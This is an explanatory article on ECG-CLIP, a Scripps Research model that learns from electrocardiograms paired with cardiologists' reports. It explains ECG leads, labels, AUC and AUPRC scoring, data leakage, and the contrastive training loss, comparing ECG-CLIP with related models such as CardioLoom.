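# ECG-CLIP: an AI model that learns from cardiologists' ECG reports and needs fewer labeled examples

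## What was reported, and what ECGs, reports and labels are

ECG-CLIP is an AI model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a short recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a given heart disease. Michael Ko, Matteo Gadaleta, Evan Muse, Eric Topol and Giorgio Quer of Scripps Research, a biomedical institute in La Jolla, California, published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 1 September 2026. The team first trained the model on more than 1.7 million ECGs from over 540,000 people, paired with clinicians' written reports, and then adapted it to particular diseases using ECGs labeled with the patient's diagnosis. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *New AI ECG Model Detects Acute MI With Fewer Labeled Examples* (2026), ECG-CLIP matched the next-best model at detecting three heart diseases while using about 91% less hand-labeled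 data on average.

If the next-best model learned from 1,000 labeled ECGs, a 91% reduction would leave ECG-CLIP needing about 90. The reduction applies only to the second stage, since the first stage used well over a million recordings and their accompanying text. The three diseases were acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack), cardiac amyloidosis (deposits of misfolded protein in the heart muscle) and hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (abnormally thick heart muscle). Quer says roughly a dozen confirmed ECGs are needed per disease. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the other models mostly caught up with ECG-CLIP when all of them had more labeled ECGs to learn from.

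Xue Zhou and colleagues published another model called ECG-CLIP in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2025. According to the University of Aizu (2025), it learned from 800,034 pairs of ECGs and text and can assess 18 heart conditions. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used the name ECGCLIP for a third model, from Shanghai and London, in *A Signal-Language Foundation Model for Broad-Spectrum Cardiovascular Assessment from Routine Electrocardiography*.

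### What an ECG records

To take a standard ECG, a nurse or technician sticks electrodes to the patient's chest, arms and legs, and a machine records the voltages between them for about ten seconds. The machine turns those voltages into twelve traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different directions. Six of them (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from the electrodes on the limbs, and the other six (V1 to V6) come from the electrodes across the chest.

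The twelve leads overlap. Lead III is lead II minus lead I, and the three leads whose names begin with "aV" can also be calculated from leads I and II, so eight leads hold all the information. *ACL-ECG* (Liu, Wu and Yuan, 2026), a method for training models on unlabeled recordings, keeps only eight for this reason. At 500 measurements a second, a common rate, a ten-second recording of eight leads contains 40,000 numbers from which a model has to detect disease. A model may need even fewer leads. *AI-enhanced reconstruction of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Mason, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier Scripps project that shared four of ECG-CLIP's five authors, closely reconstructed the full recording from leads I, II and V3.

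Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes on the ECG trace. The P wave, a small bump, marks the electrical discharge of the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, marks the discharge of the ventricles, the large lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The ST segment is the short, roughly flat stretch that follows, and the T wave appears next as the ventricles recharge for the next beat. Clinicians look for departures from this pattern as signs of disease. A missing P wave may mean that the heart's natural pacemaker has paused, and a widened QRS complex may mean that the signal is travelling through the ventricles by a slow route.

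The ST segment is the most important part of the ECG for detecting heart attacks. When part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply, the segment can rise above the baseline or sink below it. Different leads correspond to different walls of the heart, so the leads that show the shift help locate the damage. A shifted ST segment is not enough for a diagnosis, so doctors also consider the patient's symptoms, history and any earlier ECGs.

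### From machine reading to overread report

Most ECG machines print an interpretation along with the traces. Their software finds the heartbeats, works out where each wave begins and ends, measures the intervals and checks the shapes against built-in criteria. It then prints phrases such as "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm) or "right bundle branch block" (a fault in the pathways that carry the heart's electrical signals).

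These machine readings contain many mistakes. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, tested one such device on 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints. Specially trained medical students read each ECG, and two cardiologists verified their readings without seeing the machine's version. About 39% of the machine's interpretations were wrong. In one 70-year-old woman, the device missed atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm of the upper chambers, and printed "sinus rhythm" with conduction blocks and extra beats. In a 78-year-old man, it reported atrial fibrillation that was not there. The 39% comes from a single device and counts any error in the reading, so it is probably a poor guide to how often a machine gets one particular diagnosis wrong.

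*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a Swedish study of primary care, is more useful for that. It covers 988 patients in whom the software had reported one of those two rhythms, and the report was wrong in 89 of them (9%).

An overread report is the machine's reading after it has been edited by a clinician, who removes errors and adds what is missing. This makes it much better training material than the raw printout, but it can still contain errors. In the Swedish study, primary care physicians left 36 of the 89 false readings uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they should not have had. Hospital cardiologists may well catch more errors.

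### What a label is, and why it costs more than a report

A report describes the ECG trace. A label marks whether the patient has a given disease or outcome, yes or no, and ECGs marked "yes" are called positives. Sometimes the report and the label contain nearly the same information. If an ECG shows atrial fibrillation, for example, a careful cardiologist will mention it in the report, and the label can be taken from there.

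An ECG's report and its label often differ. For example, the Scripps team had ECG-CLIP predict future atrial fibrillation from ECGs with a normal rhythm. An accurate report on such an ECG would read "normal sinus rhythm", while the correct label might be "yes" because the patient developed atrial fibrillation later, which nobody could have known on the day of the recording. The team also had ECG-CLIP predict chronic kidney disease and type 2 diabetes within three years, and a firm "no" for those labels requires three years of follow-up.

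Hospitals produce reports as part of ordinary care, so a research team with access to the archive gets them at little extra cost. Labels usually take additional work. Even when the answer is visible on the trace, a cardiologist has to go through the recordings, which Liu and colleagues describe as costly and time-consuming. When it isn't visible, someone has to find it in other tests.

Cardiac amyloidosis is an example of the second kind. Its most typical ECG sign is low voltage, meaning unusually small waves, but *How Artificial Intelligence Can Enhance the Diagnosis of Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a review, reports it in 20% to 74% of cases. Up to 70% of patients have a pattern that resembles an old heart attack, sometimes without having had one. A cardiologist could competently overread such an ECG, write "possible old infarction" and not mention amyloidosis.

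So the label has to come from elsewhere. For the Shanghai model, Yu and colleagues established amyloidosis by combining imaging, blood markers and biopsy, and had senior diagnosticians verify the result. The American study *Artificial intelligence-enabled fully automated detection of cardiac amyloidosis using electrocardiograms and echocardiograms* excluded patients diagnosed by echocardiogram (ultrasound of the heart) alone. It included ECGs recorded at various times before and after the formal diagnosis. This is a reasonable way to get more positive examples, but the label then describes the patient rather than their condition at the time of the recording, so some of the earlier "positive" ECGs may contain little trace of the disease.

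Labeling takes less work if a program searches for the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals assign when patients go home. *An Open-Source Analysis of Cardiomyopathy Using Machine Learning and Electrocardiograms* did this with MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized records from a Boston hospital. With this method, researchers have to trust whatever code the hospital entered. Labels for rare diseases are also still scarce. In records from 2008 to 2022, the search found only 522 patients with a code for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, and a smaller hospital might have a few dozen.

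### Supervised baselines and foundation models

Researchers traditionally build a detector by training a model from scratch on the labels for one task. This is called supervised learning, and a model trained this way for comparison is a supervised baseline. The model's internal settings start as random numbers. The training program feeds it an ECG, compares its output with the label, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the labeled set. The model has to learn everything about ECGs through these yes-or-no labels, even that a QRS complex normally follows a P wave. This can work well with hundreds of thousands of labels, but with only a few dozen positive examples, the model is likely to fit incidental details, such as the patients' ages or the machine that recorded their ECGs. Researchers also have to start over for each new disease.

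A foundation model is trained in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection of data without labels for any particular disease. In the second, researchers adapt it to a specific task. UHN's *Harnessing AI to Decode the Heart*, an article from a Toronto hospital network about its own ECG model, gives the usual argument for this approach: a model that has already learned the basic patterns needs only a few labeled examples to learn a new task.

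ECG foundation models differ mainly in what they learn from in the first stage. Signal-only models learn from the recordings alone, while ECG-CLIP also learns from the clinicians' text. The Scripps team compared it with three signal-only models, a general foundation model that had never trained on ECGs, and two supervised baselines: a standard deep learning model and a much simpler linear model. Comparisons with the supervised baselines help show whether pretraining is useful, and comparisons with the signal-only models help show whether the text adds anything.

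Quer compares the approach to how a clinician learns, first from general physiology and then from a few specific cases, "not from a million examples". The comparison is fair for the second stage, but in the first, ECG-CLIP learned from 1.7 million ECGs, far more than any cardiologist could read in training.

### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gives each ECG a score, and a higher score means disease is more likely. The most common measure of how good the scores are is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive ECG scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

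Suppose a detector scores six ECGs, two from patients with the disease (positives) and four from patients without it (negatives). From highest score to lowest, the order is positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, negative. There are eight ways to pair a positive with a negative. The first positive outranks all four negatives and the second outranks three, so the detector ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly and its AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

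When a disease is rare, a detector can easily have a high AUC even though most of its alarms are false. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is more sensitive to these false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches. A common way to compute the AUPRC is to go down the ranked list, note the precision at each positive, and average those values. In the example, the first positive is at the top of the list, where precision is 1. The second is in third place, where two of the three ECGs so far are positive, so precision is 0.67. The average is 0.83.

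If the disease were rarer, with each negative replaced by ten that score the same, the list would have two positives and forty negatives. The AUC would stay at 0.875, because the positives would still outrank the same share of negatives. But the second positive would fall to twelfth place, behind ten false alarms, where precision would be 2/12, or 0.17, so the AUPRC would drop to 0.58.

This makes an AUPRC harder to interpret on its own. Random guessing scores about the share of positives in the data, which would be roughly 0.33 on the first list and 0.05 on the second, so the same score can be poor for a common disease and good for a rare one. Yu and colleagues chose the AUPRC as their main measure because so many of their conditions are uncommon. They report 0.900 for atrial fibrillation and 0.201 for cardiac amyloidosis. The amyloidosis score was still several times what their comparison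 models scored, which was little better than chance.

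## Collecting ECGs with their reports

### The Scripps Health archive

ECG-CLIP's pretraining data came from Scripps Health, a hospital network in San Diego. After exclusions, the team had 1,679,884 ECGs with overread reports from 538,028 patients, all recorded between 2008 and 2019.

The press release carried by HMP Global Learning Network gives slightly larger figures, "over 1.7 million" ECGs and "more than 540,000" people. Most likely, someone rounded the exact counts up to 1.7 million and 540,000 and then added "over" and "more than". The larger figures could also describe the archive before exclusions. Scripps doesn't explain the difference, which is about 1%.

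### Splitting by patient

Researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set that they hold back until the end. They have to put all of a patient's ECGs in the same set, because two ECGs from the same person resemble each other in ways unrelated to disease. This resemblance is strong enough to serve as a training task. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match two ECGs from the same patient within batches covering 512 patients.

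If one of a patient's ECGs is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can recognize the patient and repeat the label it learned for them. Researchers call this leakage. The test score then partly measures memorization, and performance drops on new patients. The risk is especially high for chronic diseases, because all of a patient's recordings may have the same label.

Splitting the data by recording would cause leakage for most of the test set. The Scripps archive has about three ECGs per patient. If a team randomly assigned 80% of recordings to the training set, a test ECG from a patient with three recordings would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of sharing that patient with at least one training ECG.

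The problem can be worse for sick patients, who have more ECGs. In *Deep learning-based electrocardiographic screening for chronic kidney disease*, a study from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, patients with the disease had about eight ECGs each, and patients without it had fewer than two. If the data had been split by recording, nearly all the test patients with the disease would also have been in the training data, but far fewer of those without it, so recognizing a patient would have been a sign of disease. The Cedars-Sinai team split the data by patient instead.

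### What the ECG machine writes

Many earlier models that learned from ECG text used MIMIC-IV-ECG, the ECG portion of the Boston hospital database MIMIC-IV. In *MIMIC-IV-ECG*, Gow, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released about 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients, recorded in the same years as the Scripps ones. Each comes with up to 18 lines of text from the ECG machine, along with measurements such as the time between heartbeats. Cardiologists had written reports on just over 600,000 of these ECGs, but Gow and colleagues left the reports' text out of the public release because they considered it sensitive.

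Models trained on the public release therefore learned from machine statements. The University of Aizu model, also called ECG-CLIP, is almost certainly one of them. It was trained on 800,034 pairs, and *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports exactly that number of machine reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG after cleaning.

Machine statements are cheap and consistent, but they cover a limited list of findings and can miss abnormalities or report ones that aren't there. In the study by Kraik and colleagues, the device missed an abnormality in 58% of the misread ECGs and reported a nonexistent one in 57%, with some ECGs having both errors. It misread 46% of ECGs from people aged 60 or over, compared with 32% of those from younger people. Hospital archives contain many ECGs from older patients, so their machine statements may be less accurate than an average error rate suggests.

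### What clinicians change

*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the automated and physician-signed versions of 159,630 ECG reports at Cedars-Sinai. Physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. That figure includes any difference in wording, so it isn't an error rate.

Physicians deleted "anterior infarct" (heart attack damage to the front wall of the heart) from 44.6% of the edited reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. The finding they added most often, to 2,565 reports, was "prolonged QT interval", which means that the ventricles take unusually long to discharge and recharge. They added "electronic ventricular pacemaker" to 1,826 reports.

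Rule-based software tends to repeat the same mistake on similar ECG traces, so a model trained on the software's statements may learn the mistake too. Random mistakes would be less of a problem because they would partly cancel out over a million examples.

The number of machine mistakes left after the overread probably depends on who does it. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. An unchanged report may have been right, or a physician may have approved it too quickly. Physicians also disagree with each other. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians' initial readings agreed on only 71% of the ECGs, and they most often missed abnormal ST segments or T waves. Children's ECGs differ from adults', so cardiologists may agree more or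 less often on adult ECGs.

Studies disagree about how much the corrections help a model. Kwak, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Machine Interpretation*, had both a machine reading and an expert's reading for more than two million ECGs. Models trained on the experts' readings consistently did better, especially on rare but clinically important conditions. Lewis and colleagues found hardly any difference. With the same model design, training on cardiologists' reports gave an average AUC of 0.897, compared with 0.895 for machine reports.

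One possible reason is the amount of text. Lewis and colleagues had 490,780 cardiologists' reports and 800,034 machine reports, so the cardiologists' text did slightly better with about 40% fewer examples. A model may well learn more from each corrected report, with the larger number of machine reports making up most of the difference. The Scripps team didn't have to choose between corrected text and a large dataset, because it had corrected text for more than twice as many ECGs as MIMIC-IV-ECG contains.

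### Notes from the rest of the hospital visit

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained MS-ECG-FM on ECG reports and other notes from the patients' records, to cover diseases that the reports leave out.

| Text | Number available | How the team linked it to an ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ECG reports | 800,034 | Identifier of the recording |
| Cardiologists' ECG reports | 490,780 | Identifier of the recording |
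| Heart ultrasound reports | 81,821 | Closest in time, within 7 days |
| Chest X-ray reports | 715,465 | Closest in time, within 7 days |
| Discharge summaries | 331,793 | All ECGs from the same hospital visit |

An ultrasound report describes the heart's structure and how well it pumps. A chest X-ray report may mention an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. A discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay, including laboratory results and final diagnoses. In the team's tests, X-ray reports and discharge summaries were the most useful texts for detecting structural heart disease.

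However, the text may not match the recording. An X-ray from six days later may show fluid that wasn't there when the patient had the ECG. A discharge summary is attached to every ECG from the stay, including any taken before a complication began, and most of it may be about an unrelated problem, such as a broken hip. Gow and colleagues also warn that most of the ECG machines' clocks were not synchronized with any outside source, so the note that looks closest in time to an ECG may not actually be the closest.

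Discharge summaries also make leakage more serious, because a test patient's summary often names the diagnosis that researchers later use as the label. Lewis and colleagues trained on 720,102 of the ECGs and excluded the test patients. Three earlier models had trained on all 800,035 ECGs, so the team left those models out of any comparison that used MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes.

### CardioLoom's reports from Shanghai

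The Shanghai and London group that built ECGCLIP also used the collection most similar to the Scripps one. In *CardioLoom*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 2,781,289 ECG–report pairs from 1,298,359 patients, all from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai between 2013 and 2023. Their collection has about 1.7 times as many ECGs and 2.4 times as many patients as the Scripps collection.

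Cardiologists wrote the reports and senior physicians reviewed them. The team then translated them into English with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Cardiologists checked 200 randomly chosen reports and found no clinically significant discrepancies. This suggests that such errors aren't common, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or about 40,000 reports in the full set. The check could also easily miss an error confined to the wording of one rare disease. The team also had to account for the many reports with identical wording, which complicate training.

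Yu and colleagues split the archive by patient before pretraining, setting some patients aside for building and testing detectors. They gave priority to patients with ultrasound-related or rare-disease labels and reserved 233,798 of the 347,001 who had them. This provided more labeled cases for the detectors but removed about two thirds of those patients from the pretraining data.

Their split couldn't prevent every kind of leakage. CardioLoom started from the learned weights of an existing model, DeepECG-SSL, which had trained on MIMIC-IV recordings. The team used MIMIC-IV-ECG as one of its outside test sets but did not establish that the test recordings were new to DeepECG-SSL.

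Both CardioLoom and ECG-CLIP learned from a single institution's text. Yu and colleagues note that a hospital's documentation habits may influence what a model learns. If its cardiologists rarely mention a minor finding, the model has little text to learn it from.

### How the choice of patients changes the model

The choice of patients also affects what a model learns. Khattak and colleagues studied this using 5,203,269 ECGs, without reports, from four sources: hospitals in Boston, Nashville and Shanghai, and a Brazilian primary care collection. They used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching items similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the items) and other items different ones. They matched two ECGs from the same patient, whereas ECG-CLIP matches an ECG with its report.

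The team pretrained one model on each of the four sources and a fifth on all four combined. They then kept each model fixed and trained a small network to predict age and sex from its embeddings. They used 10,000 ECGs from each of five labeled datasets for training and another 2,000 for testing. The results below are averages over the five datasets.

| Pretraining source | Patients | ECGs per patient | Average error in age (years) | AUC for sex |
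|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 127,041 | 8.7 | 8.19 | 0.942 |
| Nashville | 252,294 | 5.6 | 8.20 | 0.942 |
| Shanghai | 420,956 | 3.7 | 8.23 | 0.924 |
| Brazil | 424,577 | 2.6 | 8.40 | 0.934 |
| All four | 1,224,868 | 4.2 | 7.86 | 0.955 |

Training on the combined data worked best. Among the single sources, the Boston data worked at least as well as the data from Shanghai and Brazil with less than a third as many patients, although its lead over Shanghai in predicting age was not statistically significant. Khattak and colleagues think the Boston data did so well because the patients were sicker, and sick hearts produce a wider variety of ECGs than healthy ones. Among Boston patients with five years of follow-up, 35% had died, compared with about 15% in Brazil.

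That explanation is plausible, but the Boston patients also had many more ECGs each. The Boston model did worse when the team restricted it to the same two ECGs per patient throughout training, so repeat recordings probably account for some of the advantage. Age and sex are also only stand-ins for disease. If sicker patients make better pretraining data, reserving so many of CardioLoom's patients with ultrasound-related and rare-disease labels may have made its pretraining data less useful.

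A second experiment showed that pretraining on ECGs from several hospitals did not ensure that a model trained on one hospital's labels would work at another. The team took the model pretrained on all four sources, including Brazil and Shanghai, trained the add-on network on Boston labels only, and tested it elsewhere. The average error in age rose from 7.9 years in Boston to 24 years in Brazil, and the AUC for sex fell from 0.94 to 0.60. For detecting a weakly pumping heart, the AUC was 0.89 in Boston and 0.58 in Shanghai, not much better than guessing.

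The recording equipment seems to have been the cause. The model's embeddings formed separate clusters for different sources, and the Brazilian ECGs split into two clusters, one for each type of ECG machine. The two machines' traces looked alike but differed slightly in their frequencies. When the team adjusted one machine's recordings to match the other's frequencies, the separation disappeared. By contrast, the embeddings for Boston patients of different ethnic groups overlapped almost completely.

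Contrastive training encourages this shortcut. The model has to tell a patient's second ECG apart from the others in its batch, the group of examples it processes together. If the batch mixes hospitals, the model can rule out many wrong answers just by identifying the machine. Khattak and colleagues therefore filled each batch with ECGs from a single source, so the source no longer helped tell them apart. In Brazil, the error in estimated age fell to 8.0 years, and in Shanghai, the AUC for detecting a weakly pumping heart rose to 0.97. The change made much less difference on two datasets from outside the pretraining sources, one British and one German, because the original model already did well on them.

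The Scripps data come from one network, which avoids the most extreme mixing, though a network may still use several kinds of ECG machine. Matching ECGs with text also makes the shortcut harder to use, because recognizing the machine helps only if the wording of the reports varies by machine. That could happen with overread reports, which start as the machine's text and may keep some of the manufacturer's standard phrases. Khattak and colleagues did not test models that learn from reports.

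## Training the model to match ECG signals with report text

The Scripps team pretrained ECG-CLIP in two steps. They first used masked reconstruction, in which the model fills in hidden stretches of an ECG without using any text. They then used contrastive learning, in which the model learns which report belongs to which ECG. The press release that HMP Global Learning Network carried mentions that ECGs were paired with clinicians' notes but gives no details of the networks, so the settings and numbers below come from similar models and may differ from ECG-CLIP's.

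### Filling in hidden stretches of an ECG

In masked reconstruction, the training program splits each ECG recording into short segments, hides some of them at random and gives the model the rest. The model predicts the hidden voltages, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to bring the predictions closer to the real voltages. Nobody has to label the recordings, because the hidden voltages are already known.

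The number that the program tries to reduce is called the loss. In *TRACE* (2026), which describes a model for acute cardiac care, the reconstruction loss is the average absolute difference between the real and predicted signal:

loss = (1/|M|) × Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

M is the set of hidden stretches and |M| is the number of them. For each hidden stretch i, xᵢ is the real signal and x̂ᵢ is the model's prediction. Σ means the differences are added up over all hidden stretches. Visible stretches don't count, because the model could do well on those by copying them.

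Suppose three hidden voltages are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.2 millivolts, and the model predicts 0.1, 0.7 and −0.1. The errors are 0, 0.3 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.13. Pham, Saeed and Ma (2024) squared the errors instead when they trained D-BETA, the model in *Boosting Masked ECG-Text Auto-Encoders as Discriminative Learners*. In this example, squaring would raise the 0.3 error's share of the total from 75% to 90%, so training would concentrate more on large errors.

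To fill the gaps well, the model has to learn the usual patterns in ECGs. If a QRS complex is missing, the model can estimate its timing from the beats on either side and its shape from other beats in the same lead.

The choice of what to hide affects how much the model learns. If the program hides a stretch of lead III alone, the model can calculate it from leads I and II. Hiding the same moment in every lead prevents this. Pham and colleagues hid each lead with a probability of one half. At least two of the six limb leads then stay visible 89% of the time, and any two are enough to calculate the other four, so most of the difficulty is in reconstructing the chest leads.

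A model can achieve a low reconstruction loss without learning what matters medically. A missing P wave can change the diagnosis, but the wave is so small that replacing it with a flat line barely increases the loss. Reconstruction also doesn't connect shapes with diagnoses, which are in the reports. A model could fill in a chaotic rhythm fairly well without learning that cardiologists call it atrial fibrillation.

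### One batch, from signals to similarities

In contrastive learning, the training program draws a batch of ECGs and their reports. A signal encoder turns each ECG into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each report. Yu and colleagues describe these parts in detail for CardioLoom, the Shanghai model.

CardioLoom's signal encoder receives 2,500 voltages from each of the twelve leads, or 250 a second for ten seconds. Its early convolutional layers detect short shapes, such as a steep rise. Its later Transformer layers relate distant parts of the recording, so the encoder can compare the gaps between beats. The encoder outputs 768 numbers.

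The text encoder is MedCPT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on searches of the medical literature, so it starts with some medical vocabulary. Yu and colleagues kept the first nine of its twelve layers fixed, or "frozen", and trained only the last three. Some teams freeze the whole text encoder, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) did with an early ECG–text model in *Frozen Language Model Helps ECG Zero-Shot Learning*. Freezing preserves what the encoder has already learned and saves computation. But a frozen encoder can't adapt to ECG reports, where "anterior infarct" and "inferior infarct" differ by one word and refer to different walls of the heart.

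The choice of text encoder seems to matter only moderately. Pham and colleagues tried four in D-BETA and then trained simple classifiers on 1% of the usual labeled data. The average AUC was 0.776 with BERT, 0.796 with MedCPT and 0.805 with Flan-T5. Medical pretraining was evidently not essential, since Flan-T5 is a general language model, like BERT, while MedCPT was pretrained on medical text.

The two encoders were trained separately, so their output numbers have different meanings and cannot be compared directly. CardioLoom therefore attaches a small network, called a projection head, to the end of each encoder. The head converts the encoder's output into a shorter list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. Training gives these numbers a common meaning for signals and text, so the program can compare them. The heads are needed only for this comparison, so detectors later built on CardioLoom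 use the signal encoder's original 768 numbers.

The program then scales every embedding to a length of 1. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, an ECG's embedding of (3, 4) would have a length of 5 and become (0.6, 0.8). A report's embedding of (2, 0) would become (1, 0). To get their similarity, the program multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The similarity is always between −1 and 1, and is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Without the scaling, the model could raise a similarity just by producing larger numbers.

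The program calculates the similarity between every ECG and every report in the batch. The table shows a made-up batch of three patients. Patient A has a normal ECG, patient B has atrial fibrillation and patient C has a pacemaker.

| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ECG B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ECG C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The correct pairs are on the diagonal. Training should raise those three similarities and lower the other six.

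### The contrastive loss

For each ECG, the loss measures how clearly its own report stands out from the others in the batch:

Lᵢ = −ln [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

- Lᵢ is the loss for ECG number i.
- sᵢⱼ is the similarity between ECG i and report j, so sᵢᵢ is its similarity to its own report.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the temperature, a small number that controls how much differences in similarity count.
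- exp is the exponential function, which turns any number into a positive one and makes large values stand out.
- Σⱼ means adding up over all the reports in the batch, including the correct one.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The fraction in brackets is the correct report's share of the total. The loss is 0 when this share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains the loss as that of a classifier that has to pick the true partner from all the candidates in the batch.

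For ECG A, the similarities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing them by a temperature of 0.1 gives 6, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The correct report's share is 403.4 out of 413.5, or 97.6%, so the loss is about 0.025. A model that guessed at random would give each report a third of the total, for a loss of 1.10.

The temperature strongly affects the loss. At a temperature of 1, the same three similarities would give the correct report a share of only 44%, and the loss would be 0.82. Similarities can't exceed 1, so even a very good model would still have a substantial loss at that temperature. CardioLoom and TRACE both use a temperature of 0.07.

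The program also runs the comparison in the other direction, matching each report to an ECG. For report A, the similarities, in the first column of the table, are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. ECG B's similarity is closer to that of the correct match than report B's was in the row for ECG A, so the loss is higher, at 0.13. Averaged over all three patients, the loss is 0.12 from ECG to report and 0.08 from report to ECG. TRACE averages the two losses, which would give 0.10 for this batch, while CardioLoom adds them.

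After each batch, the program adjusts the encoders and projection heads to reduce this loss. In the example, most of the adjustment would come from patient B, whose ECG is nearly as similar to the "normal" report as to its own. To match this ECG more closely with its own report than with the "normal" one, the signal encoder has to detect something that distinguishes atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, such as the missing P waves.

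A larger batch makes the task harder because it is more likely to contain reports that differ only slightly from the correct one. Pham and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs to train CLIP, the OpenAI model that ECG-CLIP is named after. A batch of that size has over a billion incorrect pairings.

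### When two patients have the same report

For each ECG, the loss treats every report in the batch except its own as wrong. This causes a problem when patients have the same findings. Suppose patient B also has a normal ECG, and report B has the same text as report A. ECG A then has a similarity of 0.6 with both reports, and report A's share falls from 97.6% to 50%. The loss for ECG A rises from 0.025 to about 0.70, even though the model is right to give identical reports the same similarity.

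Researchers call report B a false negative because the program counts a good match as a bad one. In medicine, the same term means a missed diagnosis.

Many reports are identical. Pham and colleagues found only about 180,000 different texts among the nearly 800,000 machine reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG. More than 100,000 of the reports consisted of the words "sinus rhythm normal ecg". At that rate, a random batch of 128 would contain about 16 copies of that report. Even a perfect model would then have a loss of about 2.8 on each of those 16 ECGs, compared with 4.9 for random guessing.

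The Scripps reports probably repeat one another too. The clinicians' corrections would have made some more distinctive, but many ECGs are normal, and clinicians have little to add to a correct reading of a normal ECG.

Exact copies of a report in a batch do less harm than one might expect from the higher loss. The text encoder gives two identical reports essentially the same embedding, so training pulls an ECG toward its own report and pushes it away from the copy. These effects largely cancel out, so the model isn't pushed far in a wrong direction, although the loss for that ECG can't fall below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The main harm is that copies take up space in the batch that more informative comparisons could have filled.

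Reports with the same meaning but different wording may be worse. If report A is "normal sinus rhythm" and report B is "sinus rhythm, normal ECG", their embeddings differ slightly, and the model can reduce its loss by separating them further. To do that, it has to find a difference between the two ECGs that predicts the wording. If there is no medical difference, the model may learn to recognize the ECG machine as a shortcut.

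### CardioLoom's remedies

To find repeated reports, Yu and colleagues converted each report to lowercase, replaced punctuation and other symbols with spaces, and removed extra spaces. They counted reports that were identical after this cleaning as one template.

They then made the chance of drawing each ECG-report pair proportional to f^(−0.25) rather than equal for all pairs. Here f is the number of times the pair's template appears in the training data. A pair with a one-of-a-kind report has a weight of 1. If a template appears 10,000 times, each of its pairs has a weight of 0.1, so the program draws any one of them a tenth as often. Together, those 10,000 pairs still have a weight of 1,000, so the program continues to draw common templates more often than rare ones.

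Yu and colleagues chose an exponent between 0, which would have left the data unchanged, and −1, which would have made every template equally likely. Equal likelihood would have made normal ECGs very rare in training and given a report with a unique typing error as much weight as the entire group of normal reports. Even the milder correction somewhat increases the influence of such unusual reports.

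Their other change was to accept several correct matches for each ECG. The top of the fraction in the loss formula now includes every report with the same template as the ECG's own:

Lᵢ = −ln [ Σ(j in M(i)) exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

M(i) is the set of reports in the batch that match ECG i's report, including that report itself. In the example with two identical reports, the top of the fraction becomes 403.4 + 403.4, and the matching reports together have a 99.7% share. The loss for ECG A falls from 0.70 to about 0.003. The program makes the same change when it matches reports to ECGs, so one report can match several ECGs.

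This corrects the loss for exact copies, where the opposing effects mostly cancel out already. It doesn't help with reports that differ only in wording, because the cleaning step leaves "normal sinus rhythm" and "sinus rhythm normal ecg" as separate templates. The Shanghai reports are highly standardized, so exact matching probably catches more repeats there than it would in a hospital where cardiologists write more freely. Yu and colleagues introduced both changes together, and the combination slightly improved accuracy when labels were scarce.

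A possible drawback of accepting several matches is that matching with text doesn't train the model to distinguish ECGs with the same report, even though the recordings differ. Another term in CardioLoom's loss trains it to do this. The program runs each ECG through the encoder twice, randomly switching off 10% of the values each time, and trains the model to match the two resulting embeddings. Other ECGs in the batch count as wrong matches here, even if they have the same report, so the encoder has to keep some information specific to each recording.

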